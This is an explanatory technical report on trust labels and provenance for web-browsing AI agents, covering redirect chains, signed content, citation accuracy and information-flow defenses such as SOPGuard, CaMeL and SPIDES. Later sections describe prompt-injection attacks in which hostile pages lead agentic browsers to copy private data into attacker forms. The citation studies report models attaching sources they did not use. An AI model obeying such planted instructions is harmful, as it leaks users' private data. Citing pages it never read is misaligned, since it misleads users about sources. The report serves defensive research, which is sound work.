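| Each package | YUM, urpmi | Offer any old package, and add unwanted ones to an installation |
| Package metadata | Portage, Stork | Withhold updates; with Portage, also mix old packages from different dates |
| Root metadata | APT, APT-RPM, YaST | Present the whole repository as it was on an earlier date |

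The remaining attacks work because a signature stays valid after the signed file goes out of date. In a replay attack, the mirror serves an old package with a known security flaw, and the package manager accepts it because the distribution signed it. In a freeze attack, the mirror keeps serving the current list and hides every later update.

The University of Arizona's *Attacks on Package Managers* points out that checking for updates more often doesn't help, because the mirror also supplies the information about what is new.

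Cappos and colleagues proposed two remedies. A package manager can reject root metadata older than the last copy it received, which stops replay for returning users. The distribution can also put an expiry date on the metadata and sign a new copy frequently, which limits how long a mirror can hide updates. The expiry date also protects first-time users, who have no earlier copy to compare.

The researchers used a fake administrator and company name to get an official mirror listed by all five distributions they tried: Ubuntu, Debian, Fedora, CentOS and openSUSE. LWN (2008) quoted their report that thousands of computers contacted the mirrors, including some belonging to governments and the military. Developers have since fixed many of the flaws. Ubuntu's developers marked the replay problem in APT as fixed in Ulen's bug report, *Package managers vulnerable to replay and endless data attacks*.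 Signed repositories are now standard on Linux, and APT by default refuses a repository without a valid signature.

Websites rarely publish anything like the root metadata. Even if the camera maker signed each warranty page, a mirror could serve the 2019 terms with a valid signature. The agent would then quote the maker accurately but be wrong about the current warranty.

### Signed HTTP Exchanges

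The closest equivalent for web pages was the Signed HTTP Exchanges format (Yasskin, 2020), which specified how a site could sign a response so that other servers could deliver it. The site signs with the key for its domain's certificate, and the signature covers the page's address and the response headers, including a hash of the content.

If the maker had signed its warranty this way, library.example could have delivered the file and the browser would have treated it as a page from help.maker.example. Hempenius and Mullins explain in *Signed Exchanges (SXGs)* that the browser could show the original site's address instead of the delivering server's. A valid signature proved that the site's publisher vouched for that response at that address. As Yasskin notes, the format deals with publishers, not authors, so it couldn't show who wrote the text or whether it was true.

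Yasskin limited replay by making every signature expire within seven days, so a cache could still serve a warranty that was a few days out of date, but not one from last year. The limit also made the format poorly suited to archives, because a saved copy would fail the signature check within a week of signing.

The format is now nearly obsolete. Only Chromium-based browsers supported it, and it was mainly used to let Google Search load results in advance. Cloudflare (2026) announced the end of its support in June 2026, after disabling the feature in October 2025. Google Trust Services' *July 2026* (2026) announced that the company would stop issuing the necessary certificates around September 30 because few sites had adopted the standard and nobody was developing it further.

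### C2PA Content Credentials

Content Credentials, whose specification is published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), are more widely used, mostly for pictures. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record, called a manifest, to a file. The manifest contains assertions about who made the file, when, with what device, and how people or AI systems changed it. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the program that creates the manifest signs it on the signer's behalf, using their credential.

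*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, a 2026 analysis of C2PA and watermarks, explains that a valid signature shows which key signed a manifest's assertions and that nobody has altered them since, but not that they are true. A manifest can label an AI-generated image as made by a person and still pass the check. Attackers can also remove a manifest and attach a new one with different assertions. An agent therefore has to check who signed the manifest as well as whether the signature is valid.

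The check of the file itself also has gaps. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the check ignores parts of the file in an "exclusion range", so somebody could change those parts without invalidating the signature.

Leica released the first consumer camera with Content Credentials in October 2023, and Adobe and several makers of image generators now add them. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove them. Missing credentials are therefore not evidence that a file is false.

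Publishers can also sign text. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, the page of a software library, lists three methods from version 2.4 of the C2PA specification: invisible characters after the text, a marked block in a comment, and a tag in a web page's HTML. A fetch tool that keeps only readable text could easily discard the signature, so it should check for one before extracting the text.

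Content Credentials do little against replay, where an old signed file is presented as current. The time-stamps C2PA describes show that a file existed at a certain time, but not whether the maker has published a newer one, so a signed PDF of the 2019 warranty would still pass validation.

### What web archives record

A web archive can show what an address returned in the past, but not necessarily where a whole redirect chain led. Archives commonly store pages in the WARC format, which keeps a separate record for each response, including each redirect. A redirect's record contains the time, the status code and the Location header. WARC can also store a hash of the content and the address of the page where the crawler found the link.

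To replay a redirect chain, the archive's software follows the saved Location headers from one record to the next, and those records may come from different dates. The Wayback Machine uses the capture nearest in date, so it could combine a 2024 capture of short.example/a7Q with a 2026 capture of the page it redirected to, which might produce a chain that no visitor ever followed. An agent should compare the dates of all the captures in the chain, not just check the last one.

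An archived page also comes from the archive's origin, and only the archive vouches for it. This can be an advantage, because whoever buys an expired domain usually can't rewrite the old captures. But a site that cloaks could have shown the archive's crawler a different page from the one other visitors saw.

### Citations that are themselves redirects

Some search tools give an agent a redirect address as the source. Google's Gemini models have a feature called grounding, which lets them base answers on search results and list their sources. According to Google Cloud's *GroundingMetadata*, each web source has three fields: the page's address, title and domain. The record also links passages in the answer to the sources that support them. It has no field for the retrieval time, a content hash or the redirects followed to reach the page.

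The address a tool returns may be a redirect rather than the page's own address. In *Feature Request*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complains that Google's grounding tool returns only addresses at vertexaisearch.cloud.google.com, which redirect to the real pages, and that the title contains only the site's name. Google Cloud's documentation page *Grounding with Google Search* confirms that image sources come back as redirect addresses, but it doesn't say so for web pages.

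A citation of this kind is a link wrapper. The agent can use the domain field to see which site it will probably reach, but not which page. Software can't recognise two citations of the same page by comparing their addresses, and looking up the redirect in an archive won't find captures of the page it leads to. If the redirect later stops working, the user may have no way to find the source.

If the search provider permits it, the agent's software should follow the redirect when it receives the citation, check each hop, and save the final address.

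### Whether cited pages exist and support the claim

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the citations of 10 models and agents from 2024 and 2025. Between 5.4% and 18.5% of the cited addresses failed to load. The researchers looked up each failed address in the Wayback Machine and counted it as invented by the model if the archive had no capture of it from any date. By this measure, 3.0% to 13.3% of all cited addresses were invented.

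The two agents built for long research reports differed sharply:

| Research agent | Addresses that failed | Failed and never archived | Failed but archived earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |

Most of OpenAI's failed links pointed to real pages that had gone offline. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, although they couldn't inspect either system. They describe their figures for invented addresses as lower bounds, but some could be too high, because the Wayback Machine has missed many real pages.

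With a tool to check links, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each reduced their share of dead addresses to below 1%. GPT-5.1's share fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the final addresses, mainly because sites blocked automated visitors.

A link check is a low bar, however. An address passes if the old page now redirects to the site's home page, or if a new owner has replaced the text. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, went further and used a language model to judge whether each cited page supported the claim. They tested 14 models, including these four:

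| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

More searching made the problem worse. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to relevant pages.

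These scores probably understate how often the models cited correctly. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though it may have been for only some of them. They also fetched the pages again, so a page that had changed since the agent read it could have lowered the agent's score. A saved copy or hash from the agent's visit would have distinguished those page changes from real errors.

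A claim may not have come from the cited page, even if that page supports it. Rao and colleagues mention research in which, for up to 57% of citations, the model answered from its training and then attached a page that seemed to match. Asking the model for its sources can't show whether this happened, so the software needs its own record of what the agent fetched.

### A provenance record for the camera page

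W3C's PROV model, a 2013 standard, provides a vocabulary for such records. It describes entities (such as a file or a sentence), activities (such as a fetch) and agents (the people, organisations or programs responsible). In PROV terms, the fetch generated the AI agent's copy of the warranty page, and the phone number in the AI agent's answer is an entity derived from that copy. PROV standardises how to write these statements but doesn't check whether they are true.

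For the camera link, the agent's software could save the following record. The times and the hash are invented.

| Field | Value on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Page that supplied the link | Results page on search.example, loaded at 10:14:02 |
| Request 1 | search.example/click at 10:14:05, redirected (302) |
| Request 2 | short.example/a7Q at 10:14:05, redirected (301) |
| Request 3 | maker.example/go?to=maker-help.example/warranty at 10:14:06, redirected (302) |
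| Request 4 | maker-help.example/warranty at 10:14:06, loaded (200) |
| Final origin | `https://maker-help.example` |
| Content hash | SHA-256, beginning 9f3c41d7 |
| Signature status | Checked, none found |
| Canonical tag | Names help.maker.example/warranty, not confirmed |

The look-alike's name first appears in request 3, and that address came from short.example, so the record points to whoever controlled the short link. A record of only the first and last addresses would not have shown where the look-alike's address came from.

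The tool should compute the hash from the response exactly as it arrived. If it extracts the readable text, it should save a second hash of the text it gives the model, because extraction can remove a signature or alter the wording. The signature field needs a separate value for "not checked". Otherwise, a tool that can't read Content Credentials would report a signed page as unsigned.

The fetch tool or browser has to write this record, since injected text could cause the model to write a false one. Even then, it is only the operator's account of what happened. Somebody who doesn't trust the operator would want independent evidence, such as an archive's capture from the same day.

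The agent can also use the record to tell the user where the phone number came from. It can say that the number comes from maker-help.example, which it reached through a search result on December 5, and that it found no confirmation on the camera maker's own site.

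## Which trust label the landing page should get

The provenance record for the camera link lists four hosts that deserve different amounts of trust. The agent's software has to turn that record into a trust label before the agent uses the page. The label determines whether the agent may quote the terms as the maker's, open a link on the page or fill in a repair form.

### Lattices and the lower-integrity rule

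The theory behind such labels dates from the 1970s. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) assigns a security class to each file, variable and user of a computer system. A flow relation defines which classes information may pass between. An operator usually called the join, written ⊔, combines the classes of several inputs to give the class of any value computed from them, whatever the computation.

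Denning showed that under a few mild assumptions the classes form a lattice. In a lattice, any two classes have a join, the lowest class that information from both may enter. One of Denning's examples is a system with medical, financial and criminal records, where each class is a set of record types and the join of two sets is their union. A report based on medical and financial records can go only into files that may hold both.

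Denning wrote mainly about keeping secrets. The Biba model of 1977 uses the same kind of structure to protect integrity by keeping bad data out of good data. In one version, described in lecture notes from Purdue University, when a program s reads a file o, the program's integrity drops to min(i(s), i(o)), the lower of the two levels. When the program changes a file, the file's integrity drops in the same way. A program that has read one unreliable file therefore lowers the level of every higher-integrity file it changes afterwards.

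Research on AI agents often uses just two trust levels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). *Flowsh* (2026) writes their order as T ⊑ U, which means that trusted data may flow into untrusted places but not the reverse. The join of T and U is U, so data derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) states.

### Four candidate rules

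Suppose the agent's operator trusts search.example to choose results and maker.example, with its subdomains, as a source on the maker's cameras. The operator trusts no other host. The software could then label a landing page in at least four ways:

- **First address:** the page gets the label of the address that the agent first requested.
- **Final origin:** the page gets the label of the server that supplied it.
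- **Lowest trust:** the page gets the join of the labels of every host in the chain, so one untrusted host makes it untrusted.
- **Two labels:** the text gets a label from the final origin or from a valid signature on the content. The choice of page gets a separate label, which joins the labels of everyone who helped decide where the agent would land.

The table applies these rules to the camera link and to three other routes.

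| Route | First address | Final origin | Lowest trust | Two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera link, ending at maker-help.example | Trusted | Untrusted | Untrusted | Text untrusted, choice untrusted |
| A search result that leads straight to the maker's current terms | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Text trusted, choice trusted |
| A stranger's short link to the maker's terms from 2019 | Untrusted | Trusted | Untrusted | Text trusted, choice untrusted |
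| A link in the maker's newsletter that passes through a mailing company's click counter to the current terms | Untrusted | Trusted | Untrusted | Text trusted, choice untrusted |

The first-address rule gives the camera link the wrong label. The operator trusted the search engine to find pages, but the rule extends that trust to a stranger's warranty terms. The maker's open redirect would defeat the rule as easily as Bing's links defeated ChatGPT's check.

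The rule can fail even without an open redirect. Browsers replace the Origin header with "null" after some redirects because a server that received only the first origin might accept a request that another host had redirected to it. Hill (2015) called this kind of flaw a confused deputy, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of somebody who has none.

The final-origin rule handles the camera link correctly, and at least one research system for agents uses it. The system in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labels everything an agent reads with the origin of the page it came from. If the agent then tries to write that data into a page from another origin, the browser asks the user first.

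But an attacker can do harm with a genuine page. A short link to a camera maker's 2019 terms could persuade the user that a warranty has expired. A link to the maker's real repair form could carry a parameter that fills in the attacker's address as the return address, so the repaired camera goes to the attacker. In both cases the final origin is the maker's. *From Agent Traces to Trust* makes the general point that an agent can behave unsafely because of what influenced it, even if the content itself is harmless.

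The lowest-trust rule catches the short link to the 2019 terms, because the chain includes an untrusted shortener. It misses the repair form if the attacker links to it directly, because the maker's server is then the only host in the chain. The rule also rejects the harmless newsletter link. Click counters, link shorteners and email scanners are so common that an agent using this rule would distrust a large share of the pages it reached. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the general problem label explosion: labels accumulate until every piece of data carries all of them and they no longer distinguish anything.

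Browser makers had the same problem with SameSite cookies. Chromium switched off its check of the whole redirect chain, and dveditz proposed keeping Firefox's check only for cookies with an explicit SameSite setting. This suggests that the right amount of caution depends on the stakes, which a single label can't show.

### Implicit flow through the choice of page

The case for a second label rests on Denning's distinction between explicit and implicit flows. In the statement "if a = 0 then b := c", copying the value of c to b is an explicit flow. Information also passes from a to b, because anyone who can see whether b changed learns something about a. This is an implicit flow, and it occurs even when a is not 0 and the program copies nothing.

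Opening a web page involves both explicit and implicit flows. The phone number in the agent's answer comes from the landing page through an explicit flow. The owner of the short link supplied none of the digits but chose which page the agent would read them from, so there is an implicit flow from that owner to the answer.

Denning describes a machine, designed by Fenton, that tracks implicit flows by keeping a label on the program's current position. When the program enters a branch, the machine joins the label of the branch's condition to the position's label, and anything the program writes inside the branch gets the resulting label. *SPA* (2026) applies the same idea to agents, where each step inherits the label of the decision that caused it to run. In a redirect chain, a label on the choice of page tracks implicit flows in the same way. Neither work discusses redirects, so the two-label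 rule is an inference from information-flow theory.

*Trident* (2026) makes a similar separation. It uses integrity labels on values to help decide, for example, who may receive a payment, and separate budgets to limit how much untrusted information can reach the model that plans the agent's steps. The planner's decisions do not accumulate integrity labels. In a course at Colorado State University, Ray (2018) gives an older reason for splitting labels. If one label protects both secrecy and integrity, the two sets of rules conflict and no information can flow between classes, so systems use independent labels for each.

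For a link that came from a source s and led through addresses u₀ to uₙ, the two labels are as follows, where L gives the label of a source or host:

- text = L(uₙ)
- choice = L(s) ⊔ L(u₀) ⊔ … ⊔ L(uₙ₋₁)

The formula has to include the source s. Suppose a stranger's forum comment contains a link that uses the maker's open redirect. The only host that redirects the agent is maker.example, which the operator trusts, so without s the choice of page would look trusted. But the stranger wrote the destination into the link, so the label has to include the stranger.

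Denning's combining operator leads to the same result. The forwarding page computes its Location header from the address in the request, so the header's label is the join of the maker's label and the label of whoever wrote that address. By the same logic, every search result would strictly be an untrusted choice, because the search engine computes its results from pages that anybody can publish. The agent's operator has made an exception for search.example, and an attacker who can manipulate its rankings benefits from that exception.

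The software could store source names instead of a single T or U. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) defines an integrity label as the answer to "what sources influenced this data?" With Denning's set-based lattice, the camera page's text label would be {maker-help.example} and its choice label {search.example, short.example, maker.example}. The join is then a union, and the software can decide later which names matter for each action. If an operator learns that short.example has been selling expired links, they can also find every page whose choice label includes it.

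Mozilla's *Security/Origin*, an early proposal for the Origin request header, would have recorded similar information by listing the origin that started a request, followed by the origin of each redirecting server. However, a redirect to a different host name would have replaced the whole list with "null", so the camera link's route would have been lost. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the later standard, allowed several origins in the header after redirects, according to Hill. Browsers send only one because another standard requires comparing the header with an exact string.

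The two labels are not fully independent. A server builds its page from the requested address as well as its own data, and some pages repeat part of the address. If a link opens the maker's search page with the query "warranty line 555-0199", the page may well show that query in a "no results" message. The maker's server would then be supplying a phone number that the attacker wrote. Applied strictly, Denning's rule would join the two labels and bring back the lowest-trust rule.

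Judging trust in a page's text separately from trust in its address assumes that none of the text came from the address. This is reasonable for a plain path such as /warranty. If an untrusted party supplied parameters or a fragment, the software should mark the text as untrusted unless it can load the same content without them or the content has a valid signature.

A choice label also can't record influence that prevented a request. Denning gives a short program that copies a secret through a statement it doesn't execute, and the copy never receives the secret's label. Similarly, if a hostile page leads an agent to skip the maker's site, there is no redirect chain to label, and the agent's answer may still be wrong.

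### Which label governs which action

Two labels are useful only with a policy that says which one applies to each action. The following policy covers three common ones:

| Action | If the text is untrusted | If the choice of page is untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting a fact | The agent names the host and says that the maker has not confirmed the fact | The agent gives the page's date and looks for a newer version |
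| Following a link on the page | The agent opens it without cookies, after checking the address for private data | The same |
| Submitting a form | The user must approve the host and every value | The same |

When the agent quotes a fact, the text label matters most. With the stranger's short link, the agent could report that the maker's 2019 terms offered one year of cover, then search the maker's site for the current terms. The newsletter link gets the same labels, so the agent would make one unnecessary search, which is a much smaller drawback than refusing to read the page.

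When the agent follows a further link, the new page gets a fresh text label from its own origin. Its choice label includes both labels of the page that contained the link, because whoever wrote that page wrote the link, and somebody else may have sent the agent to that page. An agent that goes from maker-help.example to the maker's real warranty can therefore trust the text it finds, while its software still records that a stranger sent it there. If the software carried a single label from page to page, the agent could never trust the text of a later page once it had visited an untrusted one.

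Submitting a form needs both labels to be trusted because an attacker can choose the page, the parameters or both. This follows the "trusted action" policy in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, which permits a tool call only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context. Mozilla's proposal similarly holds that links should not trigger changes on a server, because they let people move between sites that have no trust between them. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also requires a trusted context for clicks on trusted sites, but it checks only the immediate target and leaves later navigation to the site's operator.

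Users would find the approval request for a form annoying if it appeared after every newsletter link. The agent can often avoid it by reaching the page without using the link. If the user asked for a repair, the agent can go to the maker's home page and open the repair form from there, without the stranger's parameters. The stranger's link then no longer determines which form the agent opens, because the user's request would have led it there anyway.

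*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) turns that idea into a test. Before a sensitive action, the software replaces one untrusted source in the agent's history with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would still act. If not, the software raises an alarm. For the repair form, it would replace the forum comment and ask whether the agent would still open the form with that return address.

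The test is useful as an extra warning but a weak basis for removing a label. Its confidence score is generated by the model and is not a calibrated probability. The software also removes untrusted sources one at a time. If two comments recommend the same link, removing either leaves the other, so the test could clear both.

### TrustRank and graded trust

A score between 0 and 1 could distinguish an unknown camera blog from a known phishing site, which a two-level label treats alike. The best-known way to calculate such a score for web pages is TrustRank, which *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) introduced to help search engines find spam. People first check a small set of pages and pick out the good ones, called seeds. Trust then spreads from the seeds along links, on the assumption, stated in *Topical TrustRank*, that a link from one page to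 another conveys trust.

The score t(p) of a page p is

t(p) = α · Σ t(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α) · d(p)

The sum covers every page q that links to p, and ω(q) is the number of pages that q links to. The starting value d(p) is the same for every good seed and zero for every other page, and these values add up to 1. The decay factor α is 0.85.

The formula multiplies trust by a decay factor of 0.85 at each link, so about 61% (0.85³) remains after three links. It also splits a page's trust equally among its ω(q) links, because people usually choose more carefully when they link to only a few pages. If one trusted page links to two pages and another links to three, a page they both link to gets 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 before decay.

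Redirects fit this model badly. The camera chain has three redirects, so decay alone would leave the look-alike with 61% of the search engine's trust. An attacker's site reached from a search result through one click counter would get 85%. The number of hops is weak evidence of whether anyone in the chain is dishonest. Splitting trust among destinations is more informative. An open redirect can lead to any address on the web and a popular shortener leads to millions, so each destination's share would be close to zero. That is appropriate, because such a redirect gives an agent almost no evidence that the destination is trustworthy.

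Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on 31 million sites that the AltaVista search engine had indexed by August 2003, starting from 178 good seed sites. Of the 748 usable sites in a sample they checked by hand, 82% were good. The sites with the highest scores included almost no spam. With a lower cut-off that admitted 55% of the good sites, 86% of the admitted sites were good and the rest were spam.

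That result is useful to a search engine, which only has to put better pages first. Granting permissions requires a cut-off above which an agent can safely act, and TrustRank does not supply one. Its scores also shift when seeds are added, because the seeds share a total of 1 and each one's starting value falls. A cut-off that worked last month could therefore exclude good pages today.

Some of the errors would also be easy to exploit. In a seven-page example from Gyöngyi and colleagues, a spam page scored 0.13 because a good page linked to it, while a good page that wasn't a seed scored 0.12. An attacker could get such a link by posting on an unmoderated message board. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links and scored zero, and a manufacturer's new support site could easily be among them.

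The deeper problem with TrustRank is that it adds up trust from links, so an attacker can raise a page's score by collecting many weak ones. In an integrity lattice, an additional influence can only lower the label or leave it unchanged. An agent could reasonably use a ranking score to decide which search results to read first, but it should use labels to decide whether to submit a form.

### When a redirect counts as an endorsement

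Three of the four rules stop trusting a genuine page when its publisher moves to a new domain. Suppose the camera maker changes its name and redirects maker.example/warranty to lumora.example/warranty. The new domain is not on the operator's list, so only the first-address rule still labels the genuine warranty as trusted. The two-label rule marks its text as untrusted. Van Kesteren mentions renamed companies and takeovers as legitimate reasons for redirects between domains.

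Information-flow systems have a mechanism for this called endorsement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes it as a controlled exception that lets a system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. Here the maker's redirect would be the evidence for the exception, and the purpose would be finding the maker's own warranty terms.

The evidence is good only if the maker chose the destination. The link maker.example/go?to=lumora.example would prove nothing, because whoever wrote the link chose the destination. A redirect from the maker's old warranty address is much better evidence if the address has no parameters and strangers can't create pages there. The agent's software could also request a few of the maker's other known addresses, such as the home and contact pages. If they all redirect to matching pages on lumora.example, the maker has probably moved its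 site, because a stranger who had found only an open redirect couldn't produce that pattern.

The status code helps only a little. A permanent redirect code such as 301 is consistent with a site having changed its name, but an open redirect can return one too.

An endorsement should cover no more than the redirect supports. If the maker sends customers to an independent repair company, it has endorsed that company for repairs, but the company's page is still a poor source for the warranty terms. A click counter's redirect is not an endorsement, because the counter forwards visitors to any page its customer links to.

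The software should also give each endorsement an expiry date and check the redirect again before renewing it. An intruder on the maker's server could set up a false redirect, or a stranger could buy maker.example after the company let the registration lapse. The maker might remove the intruder within a day, but an agent that had saved the endorsement permanently would keep trusting the wrong domain.

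## Keeping trust labels as the agent moves from page to page

A correct label on the look-alike's warranty page helps only if it is still attached when the agent fills in a form several pages later. The browser keeps pages from different origins apart, but an agent reads them all into one context, the running text that the model works from. There, a phone number from maker-help.example and a home address from the user's account at maker.example are both just text, and the model can copy either anywhere.

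### Where the browser's separation ends

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven agentic browsers at the University of Washington in January and February 2026. They built pages with an embedded frame from another origin, then asked each agent about the pages.

ChatGPT Atlas in its Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet read the frame's text. The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox didn't, but they also ignored frames from the page's own origin. However, Edge's agent read open tabs from different origins without asking the user.

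An attacker can use this access to steal data. Suppose a hostile page embeds a frame with private content that the page's own scripts can't read. The page also includes an instruction to put the frame's content in any summary and type the summary into a form. When the user asks for a summary, the agent copies the private text into the form, which automatically submits it to the attacker.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner made this attack work on Atlas in Agent Mode. It also worked in reverse, with an embedded frame taking text from the page around it. The reverse attack is probably more dangerous because an advertisement could do it, while the original attack is limited by the fact that sites with private data often refuse to load inside another site's frame.

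The other three products that read frames had the access the attack needs, but they didn't follow the simple injected instructions the researchers tried. The researchers weren't trying to write a sophisticated injection, so these refusals are little evidence of how the products would handle a determined attacker. The researchers concluded that in such browsers the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. The products may have changed since the tests.

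### How SOPGuard tracks origins

SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues published in June 2026, is their system for labelling text with the origin of its page. They built it into BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser. It works in four steps:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard saves the text in a label database together with the page's origin.
2. When the agent produces something new, such as a summary, SOPGuard asks the model which saved items it used. The new item gets all of their origins.
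3. When the agent is about to type text into a page, SOPGuard looks up the text's origins. If any of them differs from the page's own origin, it stops the action.
4. The user sees a warning that names the origins and chooses whether to approve the action.

Each database entry contains an identifier, the text, a set of origins O and a list J of the earlier entries it depends on. For a new item r, the set of origins is

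O(r) = ⋃ O(j), taken over every entry j in J(r)

If the agent compares the look-alike site's terms with the real site's, the comparison carries both origin labels, https://maker-help.example and https://help.maker.example. SOPGuard would then ask the user before the agent typed any of the comparison into either site.

To measure the problem, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called SOPBench. It has ten kinds of pages with private data, such as banking, email and pharmacy accounts, and five kinds of pages where the agent might write: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. In the main test, the agent does an ordinary task on a private page, then another on a page where an attacker has planted an instruction to reveal the private data. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted.

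All five browsers tested leaked data, but at widely varying rates. BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked personnel records to Reddit in 3% of runs, but it leaked nine of the ten kinds of data to Google Forms every time. When the researchers used another model to refine the injected text, the rate for personnel records on Reddit rose from 3% to 49%.

BrowserOS could leak data even without an attacker. The researchers embedded a private page as a frame in a public one and asked the agent to write a summary of the whole page in a text box. It copied private data into the box in every run. When it visited the two pages one after the other, with no injected text, it leaked nothing.

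With SOPGuard, the violation rate fell to zero in both kinds of test. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, and the agent completed about as many as before. However, Wang and colleagues don't count a transfer as a violation if the user approves it, so the violation rate doesn't measure how often a hurried user would approve a bad transfer.

### When every output inherits every origin

The weak point in SOPGuard is the second step, because a language model decides which origins a summary inherits. Giving each output every origin the agent has seen so far would be safer, but that causes label explosion, here often called over-tainting. In Wang and colleagues' example, an agent reads one site and then does an unrelated task on a second, and the user gets a warning about a harmless action.

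Trail of Bits proposed an even stricter rule. Each chat keeps a list of the origins it has loaded, and the agent may send requests only to the origin on that list, or to none if the list has several, because nobody can tell which of them influenced the model. Trail of Bits would count web search as several origins, so the agent could search for the camera warranty but couldn't open any of the results.

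Ordinary tasks often depend on outside data. In *From Observations to Authorized Actions*, Ahn and Lee (2026) examined 81 sensitive values, such as recipients and account numbers, that correct solutions pass to tools in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Of these, 44 appeared in the agent's environment but not in the user's request. For example, one user asked for a meeting with the same participants as an earlier one, and their names were in the calendar. The count comes from matching text, so it doesn't prove where an agent would get each value, but an agent that couldn't act on outside data would fail many of these tasks.

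Ahn and Lee also built a monitor for Android agents that blocks messages and other consequential actions if the agent has read from an untrusted app in the past 60 seconds and the user hasn't confirmed the action. In one test it blocked all 19 messages that an attacker had induced, but it also blocked all 20 harmless messages that the agent tried to send after reading the same content.

SOPGuard avoids most of this by asking the model which origins it used, and the answer is usually right. Wang and colleagues compared the model's answers with labels from human annotators. Their score is the number of origins in both sets divided by the number in either, so 1 is an exact match. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 scored at least 0.955 when two to ten origins were involved. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored lower.

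An attacker can try to influence those answers. The researchers tested this by injecting text telling the model to treat the page it was writing to as the only source. This raised the leak rate only slightly, partly because the text had to steer the agent and mislead the labelling at once, but they accept that stronger attacks may be possible. Denning's rule gives a guarantee because it doesn't depend on judging which inputs mattered, and SOPGuard gives up that guarantee to make the agent usable.

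### CaMeL and FIDES

Another way to limit over-tainting is to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. Willison suggested in 2023 that an agent should use two models, one that plans and one that reads. Debenedetti and colleagues developed this idea in CaMeL (2025). As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it, a privileged model turns the user's request into a Python program that fixes the agent's steps. A quarantined model reads web pages and other untrusted data, and nothing it reads can change the program.

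The split protects the plan but not the values in it. If the plan is to send a camera to the address on the warranty page, an attacker who controls that page can still supply a false address. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL deals with this by tagging every value with its sources and the people or services that may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy on those tags to allow or deny the call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo and completed a comparable share of tasks.

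A fixed program suits tasks whose steps are predictable. Web browsing is harder to program in advance, because a planner that hasn't seen the maker's site can't identify which link leads to the repair form.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* introduces FIDES, a more flexible design from Microsoft. FIDES labels all data for integrity and confidentiality, and it can hide selected data from the planning model. The agent can query the quarantined model about a hidden value, or it can read the value directly, which tightens the limits on what it may do next.

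For confidentiality, only people allowed to read both sources may read content that combines them. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex and Priya may read one email, and Alex and Marco may read another. Only Alex may read a reply based on both, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking.

Microsoft has added an experimental version to GitHub's command-line coding assistant, but it covers only some tools. Microsoft has also added a version to its framework for building agents.

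### How SPIDES labels parts of a page

FIDES relies on tools that return labelled data and have predictable effects, and a browser offers neither. A single page on the maker's site might contain the company's warranty, a stranger's review and the last digits of the user's card, all with the same origin. A click can open a link or delete an account, and the agent's software can't always predict which.

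SPIDES, which Zverev and colleagues published in October 2026, relies on websites to supply the missing labels. The user keeps a list of origins whose operators they trust. Those operators use HTML attributes to mark whether they vouch for each part of a page and which origins may read it. Unmarked parts of a trusted site count as trusted and public. Content from any other origin counts as untrusted and public, even if it is marked.

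SPIDES also keeps a label for the agent's context. This consists of an integrity level I_ctx and a set of permitted readers R_ctx, and it starts as trusted and public. Before the agent sees a page, SPIDES replaces some parts with variables, so that a stranger's review might appear only as "[var_2]". It hides a part with integrity I and readers R if

(I_ctx = Trusted and I = Untrusted) or R_ctx ⊄ R

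SPIDES hides anything that would make the context's label stricter. If the agent requests a hidden review, the context becomes untrusted. If it requests the card number, R_ctx shrinks to R_ctx ∩ R. The label never loosens during the task.

Two policies use these labels:

- **Trusted action (P_T)** holds if neither the context nor the input to the action contains untrusted information.
- **Permitted flow (P_F)** holds if o_el ∈ R_arg ∩ R_ctx. Here o_el is the origin of the page element that the agent acts on, and R_arg is the set of readers shared by all the variables in the action.

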